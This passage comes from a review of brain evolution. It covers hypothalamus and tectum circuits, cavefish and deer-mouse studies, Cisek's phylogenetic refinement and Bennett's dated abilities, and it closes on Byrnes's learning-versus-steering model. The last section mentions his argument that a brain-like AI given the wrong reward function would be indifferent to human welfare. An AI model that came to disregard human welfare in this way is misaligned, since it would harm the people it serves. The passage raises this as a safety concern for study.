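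Evidence from other invertebrates is mixed. In acorn worms, genes related to several hypothalamic peptides, including orexin, are active in nerve cells clustered around the base of the proboscis. *Molecular characterization of nervous system organization in the hemichordate acorn worm* calls this provocative, but at the time nobody had traced where the cells' fibres go. *Expression of NK genes that are not part of the NK cluster*, a study of velvet worms, mentions a possible exception in acoels, which are very simple marine worms. There is no evidence that the same genes help to form secretory cells in acoels. Acoels may have branched off before annelids and vertebrates separated, in which case the shared cell type could have arisen after acoels branched off.

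Sea squirts are much closer relatives of vertebrates. In *The hypothalamus predates the origin of vertebrates*, Lemaire, Cao and colleagues (2021) combined maps of gene activity and nerve connections in the swimming larva of the sea squirt *Ciona*. They found cell types related to several parts of the vertebrate hypothalamus, including the arcuate nucleus, which helps to control feeding in mammals. It is harder to say which part of the larva's brain corresponds to the whole hypothalamus. One research group first proposed an area that contains dopamine cells, but then found that these cells also resemble cells in the vertebrate retina. In *Monoaminergic modulation of photoreception in ascidian*, the group suggested that the hypothalamus and the retina both derive from one light-sensitive tissue in an early ancestor. If so, the larva has a single counterpart to both rather than a separate hypothalamus.

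### Turning towards and turning away

The tectum's upper layer contains a visual map. Its deeper layers contain maps from other senses, such as hearing in mammals and the detection of electric fields in lampreys, which line up with the visual map. Suryanarayana and colleagues report that in lampreys and rodents, signals from two senses strengthen each other if they come from the same place and inhibit each other if they conflict.

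The tectum also contains a map of movements, which researchers have explored by stimulating one small site at a time. In monkeys, a weak current makes the eyes jump towards the part of space that the site represents. Depending on the site, a rat may turn towards the side opposite the stimulation, as if something had caught its attention, or it may freeze, run or turn away. Stimulation has produced turns towards and away in fishes and lampreys too. Monkeys sometimes cower or try to escape when a drug blocks inhibition in the deeper layers. But electrical current spreads to neighbouring tissue and passing fibres, so electrical stimulation alone cannot show that approach and escape have separate output cells.

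The anatomy is better evidence, and it explains how the tectum can produce opposite movements. In a lamprey or a fish, signals from the left eye go mainly to the right tectum. If a predator appears on the left, an uncrossed pathway carries the tectum's output to motor centres on the right, which contract muscles on that side and turn the animal away. If prey appears on the left instead, a crossed pathway carries the output back over the midline, which contracts muscles on the left and turns the animal towards the prey.

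*Evolution of behavioural control from chordates to primates* (Cisek, 2022) cites evidence for these approach and escape circuits in lampreys, jawed fishes, amphibians, birds and mammals. The crossed pathway for approach comes from the front part of the tectum, which represents the space ahead of the animal. In many species, a weak, prey-like stimulus is enough to trigger approach, while escape requires a stronger one, such as a dark shape that grows rapidly as an attacking predator would. These looming shapes strongly excite the escape cells, and the response to them disappears when researchers inactivate the tectum.

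Stimulating different parts of the periaqueductal grey, a region beneath the tectum, makes mammals flee, freeze or give threatening calls, and can also suppress pain. Lampreys and zebrafish have a counterpart with nearly identical connections in both species, and researchers have linked it to freezing and other defence reactions in zebrafish. The mammalian periaqueductal grey also receives signals from the amygdala, but nobody has shown this connection in lampreys.

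In both lampreys and mammals, a sudden or conspicuous stimulus also reaches the dopamine cells through the tectum and makes them fire in a burst. A single dopamine cell can send one branch to the striatum and another down to the motor centres, so the burst can make a movement easier to start before the striatum has had time to affect it. The cells lie around the border between the midbrain and the forebrain in mammals and at the rear of the forebrain in lampreys, but Suryanarayana and colleagues think the two groups of cells most likely have the same developmental origin.

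### Breathing, swallowing and swimming

Much of the work of the hindbrain and spinal cord depends on central pattern generators, networks that produce a rhythm or a sequence of muscle contractions without a separate command for each one. Lampreys breathe by pumping water over their gills, and mammals by moving air in and out of their lungs. In both, a small network of excitatory cells generates the rhythm, inhibitory cells adjust it, and some cells use acetylcholine or the peptide substance P. Suryanarayana and colleagues conclude that evolution kept the circuit while the breathing organs changed greatly. They may well be right, although excitation adjusted by inhibition is a fairly simple design that could have evolved more than once. The match is also less detailed than the one between the basal ganglia of lampreys and mammals.

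The pathway that controls locomotion is similar across vertebrates. Centres in the midbrain and forebrain excite reticulospinal neurons, brainstem cells with fibres that run down the spinal cord, and these neurons activate the networks that produce the rhythm of movement. Researchers understand these networks well in lampreys, zebrafish and tadpoles, which all swim by bending the body from side to side. They do not yet fully understand how the spinal cord moves limbs, so they cannot yet compare a swimming lamprey with a walking mouse cell by cell. The reticulospinal part of the pathway is also more elaborate in mammals because it must control limbs.

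The evidence for a shared swallowing network is weaker still. All vertebrates can swallow, but researchers who studied how lampreys suck and swallow did not look for a counterpart of the mammalian network, which is in the medulla. So far only the behaviour is known to be shared, and different animals could use different networks to swallow.

### A network for social behaviour

Sarah Newman (1999), in *The Medial Extended Amygdala in Male Reproductive Behavior*, proposed that mammals have a social behaviour network that includes parts of the amygdala, the septum (an area of the subpallium near the midline), several areas in and next to the hypothalamus, and parts of the midbrain such as the periaqueductal grey. These areas are connected to one another, respond to sex hormones and take part in more than one kind of social behaviour. Newman suggested that sex, aggression and parental care come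 from different patterns of activity across this network, rather than each having its own centre.

In *Evolution of a Vertebrate Social Decision-Making Network* (2012), Lauren O'Connell and Hans Hofmann looked for this network in other vertebrates. They combined it with the dopamine system involved in reward, which gave them 12 brain regions. They then compared where ten genes important for chemical signalling are active in 88 species of mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and bony fishes. The patterns were very similar across the five groups. The locations of receptors had changed less than those of the cells that make the chemicals acting on them.

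This comparison is broad but coarse. A toad and a mouse with the same receptor in the same brain region can both respond to the same chemical there, but the response may lead to different behaviour. O'Connell and Hofmann also had to decide beforehand which part of a fish's telencephalon corresponds to, for example, the amygdala, so their results cannot settle disputes about those matches. They did not include sharks or lampreys, so the evidence traces the network to the common ancestor of bony fishes and land vertebrates, not to the first vertebrates.

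### The hypothalamus of cavefish

An ancient brain region can contain many cells that evolved more recently. Even the hypothalamus has lost parts in some lineages, so a mammal's hypothalamus is not simply a fish's with more added. Most vertebrates have hypothalamic cells that touch the fluid inside the brain and contain serotonin or dopamine, but *The Neuromeric/Prosomeric Model in Teleost Fish Neurobiology* reports that placental mammals lack them. Many fishes also have a pouch of hypothalamic tissue called the saccus vasculosus, which helps them respond to changes in day length, but land vertebrates have lost it.

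Gene duplication has changed the region too. Zebrafish have two versions of the gene for AgRP. According to *Novel hypophysiotropic AgRP2 neurons and pineal cells revealed by BAC transgenesis*, the two may have split the original gene's functions in the hypothalamus and preoptic area. One also seems to have gained a new function in the pineal gland, which senses light in fishes.

Shafer, Sawh and Schier (2022) studied such changes cell by cell in *Gene family evolution underlies cell type diversification in the hypothalamus of teleosts*. They measured gene activity in about 130,000 cells from the hypothalamus and preoptic area of zebrafish and Mexican tetras. The tetra has a sighted surface form and several blind, pale cave forms. The surface and cave forms separated only 250,000 to 500,000 years ago, while the zebrafish and the tetra diverged more than 150 million years ago, so the researchers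 could look for change over both a short and a very long time.

They sorted the cells into 194 groups and found 151 of them in both species. That is a lot of agreement after 150 million years, although they generously counted a group as shared if each species contributed more than a tenth of its cells. Each of the other 43 groups came almost entirely from one species.

In *Diversity in the brain* (2021), a press release about the study, the University of Basel claimed that about a quarter of some two hundred types of nerve cell are specific to one species. The paper's figure is much lower, because only 13 of the 43 groups consisted of nerve cells. Another 19 were blood or immune cells, and the rest were mostly supporting cells or cells lining vessels and cavities. Shafer and colleagues also warn that some of the 13 may be temporary states of cells, or cells from a spot they happened to sample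 in only one species.

The shared groups had changed as well. Cells of the same type often used different copies of a duplicated gene in the two species. For example, the best marker for cells that release the excitatory transmitter glutamate was one copy of a gene in zebrafish and another copy in tetras. Such a swap may barely affect what the cell does, but a researcher who compares genes one by one would underestimate how similar the cells are.

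The genes for neuropeptides and transmitters matched better across the two species than any others, including those for transcription factors. This fits poorly with the rule that transcription factors are the better guide to a cell's ancestry. Evolution may preserve what a hypothalamic cell releases while changing the genes that control it. The evidence about control is indirect, however, because Shafer and colleagues inferred which factors regulate a peptide from genes that were active together, and did not test this by switching the factors off.

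The differences between surface fish and cavefish were mostly smaller. In a separate analysis of the tetras, 19 of 166 cell groups were specific to one form, and only four of those were groups of nerve cells. But some of the shared nerve cells worked differently. In surface fish, the cells that made oxytocin also made vasopressin, but in cavefish they made only oxytocin. Galanin, a peptide involved in sleep, was more active in surface fish.

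Alié and colleagues counted nine types of neuropeptide cell in the developing forebrains of cave and surface fish, and found that the numbers differed for six of them. They traced the differences to signals that act early in the embryo. *An Adult Brain Atlas Reveals Broad Neuroanatomical Changes in Independently Evolved Populations* reports that the adult hypothalamus is larger in cave fish than in surface fish, by 85 per cent in one cave population, 185 per cent in another and 263 per cent in a third. Only some of its nuclei had changed, so the region did not enlarge uniformly.

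Cavefish sleep much less than surface fish, search for food constantly and no longer swim in schools. Their altered hypothalamus may contribute, since the hypothalamus helps to control sleep and feeding, but a difference in cells alone does not show which behaviour it causes. The hypothalamus may also be only part of the explanation. The preprint *Cave adaptation drives coordinated transcriptional remodeling across diverse cell types* (Ricemeyer, Gallman and colleagues, 2026) describes changes in gene activity in many kinds of cell in the cavefish brain.

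### The escape threshold of deer mice

The brainstem has also continued to evolve. *Behavioral evolution contributes to hindbrain diversification among Lake Malawi cichlid fish* (York, Byrne and colleagues, 2019) links differences in the hindbrain of closely related fishes to differences in their behaviour. In one midbrain case, researchers have also tested cause and effect.

Baier, Reinhard and colleagues (2025) compared two sister species of North American deer mice in *The neural basis of species-specific defensive behaviour in Peromyscus mice*. *Peromyscus maniculatus* lives in dense prairie vegetation, and *Peromyscus polionotus* lives in open fields. The researchers showed each mouse a dark shape expanding overhead, like a diving bird. The prairie mice usually ran, while the open-field mice tended to freeze. All the mice were born in the laboratory, so they could not have learned these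 responses from predators in the wild. A third species also ran, which suggests that the tendency to freeze evolved in the lineage leading to the open-field mice.

Both species can freeze or run, but they differ in how strong a threat must be to make them switch from freezing to running. When the shape was faint, most mice of both species froze. At medium contrast, 24 of 25 prairie mice escaped, but only 6 of 28 open-field mice did. At full contrast, most mice of both species escaped, although the open-field mice usually froze first. Baier and colleagues estimate that the open-field mice need a threat about twice as strong to make them escape. The difference persisted when the researchers removed the shelter from the arena or replaced the shape with an unpleasant sound.

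The result with sound made the eyes an unlikely source of the difference. The looming shape activated the superior colliculus, the mammalian tectum, to a similar degree in both species, so the difference did not arise there either. The species differed at the next stage, in the upper part of the periaqueductal grey. The activity of cells there rose and fell with running speed in prairie mice but had little to do with running in open-field mice, even when they were escaping.

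The researchers then used light to activate the region's cells, and prairie mice tended to speed up while open-field mice tended to slow down. When a drug inhibited the cells, the prairie mice ran later, and the timing of their escapes became indistinguishable from that of the open-field mice. The groups were small, with seven or eight mice per species receiving the light-sensitive protein, but the recordings, the activation and the inhibition all implicated the same region.

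Both species could still escape when their periaqueductal grey was inhibited, so other pathways must also be able to start an escape. This may have made the region easier for evolution to change, because weakening one of several pathways would leave an animal slower to run but still able to escape. Hopi Hoekstra, who co-led the study, argues in VIB's *Scientists discover brain switch that controls freeze-or-flight survival instincts* that natural selection often adjusts existing circuits instead of building new pathways. Selection is a plausible cause here, since running is conspicuous in an open field and a mouse in thick vegetation can dart into cover, but the experiments did not test whether either response helps mice survive in the wild.

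The two species have similar proportions of excitatory and inhibitory cells in the region, and the cells are about equally easy to excite. Baier and colleagues therefore suspect that the open-field mice have stronger inhibitory input to the cells that start an escape. They have not yet found the connections or genes responsible, and the circuits between the periaqueductal grey and the muscles may also differ.

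## How does phylogenetic refinement explain behaviour?

Paul Cisek, a neuroscientist at the University of Montréal, proposes building theories of behaviour in the order in which brain mechanisms evolved. His method, called phylogenetic refinement, starts with the earliest animals that had nerve cells and treats each later mechanism as an extension of an older one. He thinks categories such as perception, memory and decision making are a problem, because regions such as the tectum and hypothalamus don't fit neatly under them. The tectum can turn an animal towards prey or away from a predator, and the hypothalamus can make it hungry enough to look for food.

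### Where the usual categories came from

Psychologists commonly divide the mind into perception, which takes in information, cognition, which processes it, and action, which carries out the result. Cisek traces this division to philosophers such as Plato and Descartes, who believed that the mind was not physical. A non-physical mind would need one way to receive information from the world and another to act on the world. Scientists later replaced the non-physical mind with computation in the brain, but they still placed that computation between perception and action. Cisek argues that anyone who rejects the non-physical mind should also reconsider this division.

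The categories also match the brain poorly. Activity related to "decision making" or "working memory" is spread widely across it, and a single cell can take part in both "attention" and "intention". *No one knows what attention is* (Hommel, Chapman and colleagues, 2019), which Cisek co-wrote, describes a dispute in its fifth decade over the posterior parietal cortex, a region towards the top and back of the brain. Some researchers think this region directs attention, because its cells track where an animal is attending and damage there often makes people ignore part of the space around them. Others think it forms intentions to move, because the same object can produce different activity depending on what the animal is about to do with it.

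Behavioural findings also make the distinction less clear. People see details better at a spot they are about to reach for, even if their eyes stay still. Preparing to grasp makes it easier to notice an oddly sized object, and preparing to point makes it easier to notice an oddly placed one. Hommel and colleagues would drop "attention" as the name of a brain system and instead study the many processes that select one thing over another.

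Cisek's deeper reason for distrusting the usual categories comes from how brains evolve. Mutations alter how embryos develop, and natural selection keeps the alterations that happened to help earlier generations. Each change has to be possible in an animal that already exists, so many good designs never arise. Because evolution does not define a task and then design something to perform it, as an engineer would, there is little reason to expect one brain part for each task on a psychologist's list.

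Cisek wants the categories used to explain behaviour to divide in the same order as the brain's circuits did during evolution. In his draft scheme, behaviour is a specialised form of metabolism, since both keep an animal in a state it can survive in, and object recognition is a specialised part of choosing what to do. "Decision making" has no single place in the scheme because the mechanisms behind it arose at different times. The hypothalamus switches between sleeping and waking, the tectum between approach and escape, and the neocortex between one reaching movement and another.

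This is a good argument against looking for one brain system behind each word, but a weaker one for abandoning the words. "Wing" is a poor category for tracing ancestry, since birds and bats evolved wings separately, but anyone studying flight needs it. "Attention" could be just as useful for describing what people do, even if several unrelated circuits produce it. Cisek is more cautious about "cognition", which he says is still an open question. He allows that humans might have a separate step-by-step system for thinking on top of the older circuits, but doubts that a few million years were enough for such a large redesign.

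Cisek also uses evolutionary history to test other theories. According to one, the human motor system constantly works out which of all possible future movements would reach the goal at the lowest cost. He asks when an ancestor would have acquired a measure of cost and reorganised its movements around it. He concedes that someone may find an answer, so the question identifies a gap in the theory but does not refute it.

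### A hungry fish meets a predator

Cisek describes all behaviour as feedback control. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating when a room is cold, and the warmth then removes the reason for heating. Cisek calls the conditions that motivate an action its impetus. They can be inside the animal, outside it or both, and the action tends to reduce or remove them. He calls an action that the surroundings make possible an "affordance", a term he takes from the psychologist James Gibson. A gap between rocks affords shelter to a fish small enough to fit through it.

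| Impetus | Action | Effect on the impetus |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger, with food present | Exploit: approach and eat | Hunger falls and the food runs out |
| Hunger, with no food present | Explore: travel elsewhere | The animal is more likely to find food |
| Threat | Escape | The animal gets away from the threat |

Suppose a small, hungry fish finds a patch of larvae. It eats them all but is still hungry, so the impetus to eat gives way to the impetus to explore. Swimming off raises its chances of meeting both food and predators. When a larger fish rushes at it, the small fish flees, and this escape response suppresses eating and searching. Once the fish is safe, the threat no longer suppresses its hunger, and it starts searching again.

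Each loop in the table is a negative feedback loop. Hunger in the presence of food increases eating, and eating decreases hunger, so the loop corrects the disturbance. If eating increased hunger instead, the disturbance would grow.

The fish uses the sight of the predator both to detect a threat and to guide its escape. Any large, dark shape that grows quickly counts as a threat, whatever its details. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour in natural conditions, call such a cue a key stimulus. To escape, the fish also needs information about affordances, here where the predator is and which directions are open. Cisek emphasised this difference in 2022 because he thinks separate parts of the pallium later specialised in the two kinds of information.

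He admits that describing behaviour as feedback is rather obvious. Almost any action can count as reducing whatever motivated it, so this part of the theory is hard to refute. His claims about which circuits control the loops, and when those circuits arose, are easier to test.

### Two nerve nets

Cisek's sequence begins more than 700 million years ago with animals shaped like an upside-down cup. Cells near the closed top, which he calls the apical nervous system, sensed chemicals and light and released hormones. A ring of cells around the opening, or blastopore, formed the blastoporal nervous system, which sensed touch and contracted rhythmically. One rhythm drew in water and food, and another pushed water out quickly and moved the animal along. If the apical cells detected food, their hormones favoured drawing in water, but if they detected none and the animal was hungry, it travelled.

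As bodies grew longer, the two nets merged at one end, where some lineages later evolved a head and brain. On this account, the apical net became the vertebrate hypothalamus and the blastoporal net became the rest of the nervous system. The best support is that worms and fishes share sensory cells that also release hormones. But the cup-shaped animal is a reconstruction, and Cisek calls the feeding scenario hypothetical.

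Many marine larvae have an apical organ that could be a remnant of the apical net. *An ancestral apical brain region contributes to the central complex*, a study of beetles, notes that animals usually lose this organ at metamorphosis, and that neither insects nor vertebrates have a clear anatomical counterpart. Researchers therefore have to compare genes. One set of genes that helps form the apical organ is also associated with hormone-releasing cells in very different animals. This fits Cisek's account, though shared genes are weaker evidence than matching organs would be.

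*The Cambrian fossil Pikaia, and the origin of chordate somites* compares Cisek's two-net account with a three-part model based on acorn worms. In that model, the front of the blastoporal net was mainly for feeding and the rear was for locomotion. This would keep Cisek's two nets, but feeding and locomotion would have had partly separate machinery instead of depending on two rhythms of one ring.

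Biologists also disagree about the ancestor of the bilaterians, the large group that includes worms, insects and vertebrates. *Development of the larval anterior neurogenic domains of Terebratalia transversa (Brachiopoda)* lists several possibilities, including an ancestor that already had a three-part brain and a simpler one whose descendants evolved brains several times. *Evolution of bilaterian central nervous systems* and *Phylogenetic tracing of midbrain-specific regulatory sequences suggests single origin of eubilaterian brains* favour a single origin. If they are right, we can learn about our own early brain from worms and insects, but a single origin doesn't establish that the brain came from two nets. Fossils help little because, according to *Embracing the comparative approach*, the small worm-like animals that lived long before the Cambrian left only traces.

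Comparing cell types could provide a better test. If Cisek is right, hypothalamic cells should have more in common with cells at the apical end of a young sea anemone than with cells around its mouth. If they resembled both equally, the two-net account would lose much of its support.

### The dopamine switch

In Cisek's account, dopamine switched these early animals between exploiting and exploring, an idea he takes from Hills and colleagues. Eating kept an animal's dopamine high, so it stayed where food was plentiful. When it found less food, its dopamine fell and it moved on. Vertebrates later evolved short bursts of dopamine that signal a sudden improvement and strengthen the action that led to it.

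As evidence, Cisek points out that dopamine makes nematodes, flatworms, molluscs and vertebrates search a small area more thoroughly. These animals are all bilaterians, so the comparison traces the switch back only as far as their common ancestor. Cisek places it earlier, before the split from the cnidarians, the group that includes jellyfish and sea anemones. He also notes that many living things alternate between short local movements and long journeys, a pattern called a Lévy walk. But microorganisms, which have no nerve cells, do this too, so the pattern doesn't show that dopamine is responsible.

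The genetic evidence favours a later date. According to *The monoaminergic system is a bilaterian innovation*, the genes needed to make, detect and break down dopamine and related transmitters first appear as a complete set in bilaterians. *The genetic factors of bilaterian evolution* dates the dopamine and serotonin receptors to the same point, but acknowledges chemical and functional evidence that cnidarians have both transmitters. *Neural architecture and regeneration in the acoel Hofstenia miamia* finds that an acoel worm and cnidarians share many genes for making transmitters. An early animal may therefore have made dopamine without the full system for using it.

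The feedback loop could have worked without dopamine. *Evolution of glial cells* suggests that the first nervous systems relied heavily on peptides, and Cisek attributes the hunger signal to a peptide, neuropeptide Y. A peptide could also have controlled the switch until dopamine took over that role.

A larger difficulty is that these animals may not have foraged at all. Max Bennett (2021) argues in *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* that early cnidarians probably resembled sea anemones, which mostly wait for food to reach their tentacles. He thinks the swimming form of jellyfish evolved later. Researchers could test Cisek's date by changing dopamine levels in several kinds of cnidarian. If this never affected the balance between feeding and travelling, the switch between the two probably arose in bilaterians.

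### Escape, then approach

The evidence for the next steps is better because of amphioxus, a small, fish-shaped filter feeder that has a nerve cord but no backbone. It is a chordate, like sea squirts and vertebrates. Amphioxus has a single patch of light-sensitive cells at the front of its nerve cord. When a shadow falls on the patch, a small group of neurons passes the signal to cells that start fast swimming. The genes active in these neurons suggest that the neurons are homologous to the vertebrate tectum. If so, the common ancestor of amphioxus and vertebrates probably had this escape circuit.

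In Cisek's reconstruction, the patch then split in two, and the halves moved to the sides of the head and became eyes that drove the tectum's uncrossed escape pathway. The crossed pathway for approach came later, and living lampreys have both pathways.

Approach and escape also require different ways of combining information. A fish threatened from two directions can average the two escape routes and flee from both predators at once, but if it averaged the directions of two pieces of food, it would swim between them and miss both. In the approach circuit, cells for different targets must therefore compete, with the cells for one target silencing the others. Cisek reports that studies of zebrafish have found both patterns, in behaviour and in midbrain circuits. This difference between approach and escape is among the most successful predictions of his account.

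The order of the two steps is less certain, because the amphioxus line could have lost a visual approach circuit. The order also applies only to vision. Bennett notes that nematodes and flatworms turn towards the smell of food, so animals could probably approach things long before they had a tectum. If researchers found a crossed pathway for visual approach in amphioxus or in sea squirt larvae, Cisek would have to move the visual approach step back to the first chordates or earlier.

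### The cortex as part of the hypothalamus

Cisek next explains the origin of the telencephalon, using a map by Luis Puelles that divides the neural tube into segments from front to back, each with an upper and a lower part. Puelles places the hypothalamus in the two front segments. In Cisek's interpretation, the first segment controls the body by releasing hormones, and the second controls foraging. In early vertebrates, the upper part of the second segment had a region for smell, and this region expanded into the telencephalon. Smell allowed an animal to judge food before eating it.

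On this map, the human neocortex is a greatly enlarged part of a hypothalamic segment. Cisek admits that the idea is unfamiliar but thinks it reflects how the brain works. The hypothalamus monitors the animal's general state, and the telencephalon guides the interactions with the outside world that keep this state within bounds.

Manning and colleagues dispute the map's grouping of the hypothalamus with the telencephalon, and the newer zebrafish scheme separates the two. If either is right, the cortex is not literally part of the hypothalamus. Cisek's hierarchy might still hold, because researchers can work out what controls what from connections and experiments on behaviour. Even if Puelles is right, a region's place in the embryo doesn't determine what it does in the adult.

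Cisek bases his picture of the early chordate nervous system on a study of amphioxus, *Molecular regionalization of the developing amphioxus neural tube challenges major partitions* (Albuixech-Crespo, López-Blanch and colleagues, 2017). He describes a tube with two main regions, a front one that mostly became the hypothalamus and a rear one that became the hindbrain and spinal cord. The escape neurons were at the back of the front region and later became the midbrain. This supports the idea that the familiar parts of the brain separated from larger, simpler regions. But Puelles co-wrote the study, so it is not an independent check on his map.

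In *The dorsoanterior brain of adult amphioxus shares similarities in expression profile*, Benito-Gutiérrez, Gattoni and colleagues (2021) report that the upper front part of the adult amphioxus brain resembles the vertebrate telencephalon in its active genes and kinds of neuron. If the resemblance comes from a common ancestor, the telencephalon had a forerunner before vertebrates existed, and vertebrates enlarged it. This would fit Cisek's general rule that new structures grow out of old ones, but the process would have begun earlier than he suggests.

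The similarity could instead be convergent, or vertebrates and amphioxus could have reused the same genes separately. Benito-Gutiérrez and colleagues studied adults, and a structure that forms late in life would be easy to miss in embryos and larvae. Tracing where the region develops could test Cisek's account. If it grows from tissue next to the counterpart of the hypothalamus, that would support the idea of an outgrowth. If it is homologous to the telencephalon but arises elsewhere, this step in his account is probably wrong.

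### Exploiting and exploring in the pallium

Cisek thinks the early telencephalon continued the old division between exploiting and exploring. He assigns exploiting to the ventrolateral pallium, which combined smell, touch and sight to identify the animal's situation. It released the tectum's approach or escape circuits through the subpallium, and learned through bursts of dopamine which response suited which situation. He assigns exploring to the medial pallium, the future hippocampus, which learned how smells and landmarks change as an animal moves and used this to find better places.

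The evidence that the medial pallium had a role in exploring is good. Bennett cites experiments in which goldfish and turtles with damage to the counterpart of the hippocampus could not learn a location by its position among landmarks, but could still learn to follow a single cue. Cisek adds that a toad's medial pallium becomes more active when the toad uses the layout of its surroundings to find water. If fishes and amphibians did not need the medial pallium for these tasks, there would be little reason to think that early vertebrates used it for exploring.

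The evidence for the other half of the division, the "ventrolateral pallium", is weaker. Cisek provisionally groups the ventral, lateral and dorsal strips under this name for simplicity. The structures that develop from these strips in living animals have functions too varied to show that the first vertebrates used all three strips to exploit nearby food.

Cisek also uses the medial pallium to explain how animals acquire knowledge they don't need immediately. At first, animals may have learned routes only while hungry. If they later kept learning when well fed, they would have built up a map they could use later. This is a plausible way to get from controlling movement to representing the world, but Cisek offers it only as a possibility and can't date it.

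### The dorsal pallium and its action maps

Vertebrates can see much further in air than in water, so on land distant landmarks became useful and animals had more possible actions to choose from. Cisek proposes that the dorsal pallium of early amniotes began to detect affordances, such as places to climb, rest or hide.

He acknowledges an obvious objection. In living reptiles, visual signals keep very little of their spatial layout by the time they reach the dorsal cortex, so it can't form even a rough image. He answers that the dorsal pallium didn't need an image, because the tectum already had a detailed map and could steer. The dorsal pallium only had to recognise that a hiding place was available and release the right behaviour.

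As an animal approaches a good hiding place, the dark interior expands slowly in its view, while the brighter surface above moves upwards more quickly. A cell could detect this combination from brightness, motion and rough position, and neurons in the turtle's dorsal cortex respond to all three. Cisek's theory predicts that cells able to detect hiding places should respond differently after a loud noise or a looming shape. As of 2022 he knew of no experiment that had tested this. If the cells' responses did not change with danger, his explanation of the dorsal pallium would look much less likely.

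Early mammals became nocturnal and relied less on sight and more on smell, hearing and touch. They could use touch, especially from the whiskers, to find where to squeeze through or what to grasp. Cisek thinks this shift in the senses favoured a larger dorsal pallium, which in mammals became the neocortex. Fibres from the thalamus enter the neocortex at right angles to its surface and form columns, whereas fibres in a reptile's dorsal cortex run along the sheet. The neocortex could therefore grow by repeating columns without much extra wiring.

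Mammals also gained loops that run from the cortex through the basal ganglia and thalamus and back to the cortex. In Cisek's account, these loops let the basal ganglia release circuits in the cortex as well as in the midbrain.

Cisek describes the resulting neocortex as a set of parallel action systems. He imagines a small, insect-eating mammal at a fallen tree trunk. One system guides its search along the trunk, another controls digging and sniffing, and a third controls eating once the animal uncovers a nest. The basal ganglia help select which system is active. Cells within that system then compete to determine where the animal digs or which insect it eats, much as cells in the tectum compete to determine a target.

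The evidence is strongest for living mammals. Several laboratories have stimulated the cortex in macaques, squirrel monkeys, bushbabies, tree shrews and rodents, and found zones for different natural actions, such as reaching, defence and bringing food to the mouth. There is also evidence that the cortex, not the basal ganglia, chooses between movements of the same kind. Cisek is less sure that the basal ganglia choose between kinds of action.

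The three systems of the first mammals are more speculative. He places the system for searching on the inner side of the hemisphere, and so predicts that early mammals had a movement area in the cingulate cortex like the one in primates. This prediction would probably be wrong if monotremes, marsupials and most placental mammals lacked such an area.

In primates, the systems for handling objects expanded most, and gaze became important for choosing between objects. A monkey can compare fruit from a distance before risking a journey through the branches. It can also value an action for what it makes possible next, such as pulling down a branch to bring a fruit within reach. Cisek thinks control of immediate movement gradually extended in this way to more distant goals.

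He stops before human language and social life, and describes the result as a rough sketch of a monkey's brain. A commentary, the Psychonomic Society's *#time4action*, welcomes the breadth of his evidence but says he needs more detailed arguments about representation, and asks how mating, parenting and flocking would fit into his theory. Social behaviour is a serious gap, because the hypothalamus and midbrain control it in many vertebrates, and a theory based mainly on food and predators may have missed some of the oldest divisions in the brain.

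### Bennett's thirteen hypotheses

Bennett, an independent researcher in New York, starts from phylogenetic refinement but focuses on abilities rather than circuits. He proposes when 13 abilities arose in the lineage leading to humans.

| Early members of the group | Abilities that Bennett thinks arose there |
|---|---|
| Bilaterians | Steering towards or away from a stimulus; learning associations |
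| Vertebrates | Navigating by a mental map; timing intervals; learning when an expected event does not happen |
| Mammals | Imagining options before choosing; learning from what might have happened; remembering episodes |
| Primates | Planning for a future need; understanding what others think; learning skills by watching |
| Humans | Language; music |

He tests each hypothesis in three ways. First, varied members of the group, including those from early branches, should have the ability and produce it with homologous brain parts. Second, animals outside the group should lack the ability or produce it differently, or the simplest family tree should suggest that the group adapted an older structure for it. Third, the ability should have been useful to the group's early members, given how they probably lived.

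Bennett's case is fairly strong on learning from an event that does not happen. An animal first learns that a light predicts a shock. It can then prevent the shock with an action that leaves the light on, so its only reward is that the shock doesn't come. Fish, mice and dogs can learn this, while crabs, ants and honeybees fail. Bennett suggests that an animal must know when to expect the shock before it can notice that it hasn't come. In one experiment, honeybees could not distinguish intervals of 15, 30, 60 and 120 seconds.

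Much less evidence supports the mammalian hypotheses. Rats at a fork in a maze sometimes look back and forth while cells in the hippocampus become active in the order they would if the rat ran down each path. In another task, rats that give up a better meal for a quicker one look back at the meal they gave up and tend to wait longer next time. These are good reasons to think that rats consider alternatives, but Bennett knows of no published study that has tested other vertebrates for either ability in the same way, so he calls both hypotheses tentative.

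Birds are a problem for several of Bennett's dates for when abilities evolved. Pigeons can answer unexpected questions about what they have just done, which is his test for remembering episodes. Some evidence also suggests that birds plan for future needs and understand what others can see. Bennett argues that birds evolved these abilities separately, since their brains have changed so much and nobody has reported such memory in other reptiles. He may be right, but he also says that nobody has published tests for it in those reptiles. If lizards and turtles passed, the ability could date from the first amniotes.

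Bennett differs from Cisek mainly in keeping many of psychology's categories. A category such as "episodic memory" may cover several mechanisms with different evolutionary histories, in which case it has no single date of origin. Bennett partly guards against this by requiring homologous brain parts, but this also makes his hypotheses harder to refute. He predicts, for example, that more invertebrates will fail to learn from the absence of an expected event, or will succeed using circuits that evolved independently. A crab that learned this way would therefore count against him only if its circuit shared an origin with the vertebrate one. A lamprey that failed to learn this way would be harder for him to explain, although its lineage could have lost the ability.

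## What does the learning-versus-steering model claim about the brain?

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who now does AI safety research, sorts the parts of the brain by how they become useful to the animal, whereas Cisek sorts brain mechanisms by the order in which they evolved. In Byrnes's model, most of the human brain is a Learning Subsystem, which is useless at first and has to learn whatever it contributes. A much smaller Steering Subsystem works from birth because genes specify most of its circuits, and it supplies the signals that guide the learning.

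He presents the model in a series of online posts, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, which he began in 2022. Most of the anatomy is in two of them, *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* and *Two subsystems*. He last revised both in January 2026.

Byrnes wrote the series because he expects that engineers will build AI that learns the way a brain does. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trying to raise a score, which is calculated by a piece of code called the reward function. The Steering Subsystem plays this part in Byrnes's model of the brain. For example, it makes pain bad, and it makes food good when the animal is hungry. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), he argues that a brain-like AI with the wrong reward function would be indifferent to human welfare, and that nobody yet knows how to write the right one. He therefore wants to know how the human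 brain comes to care about things like compassion and justice. His accounts of the brain and of AI are separate, and either could be right even if the other is wrong.

### Learning from scratch

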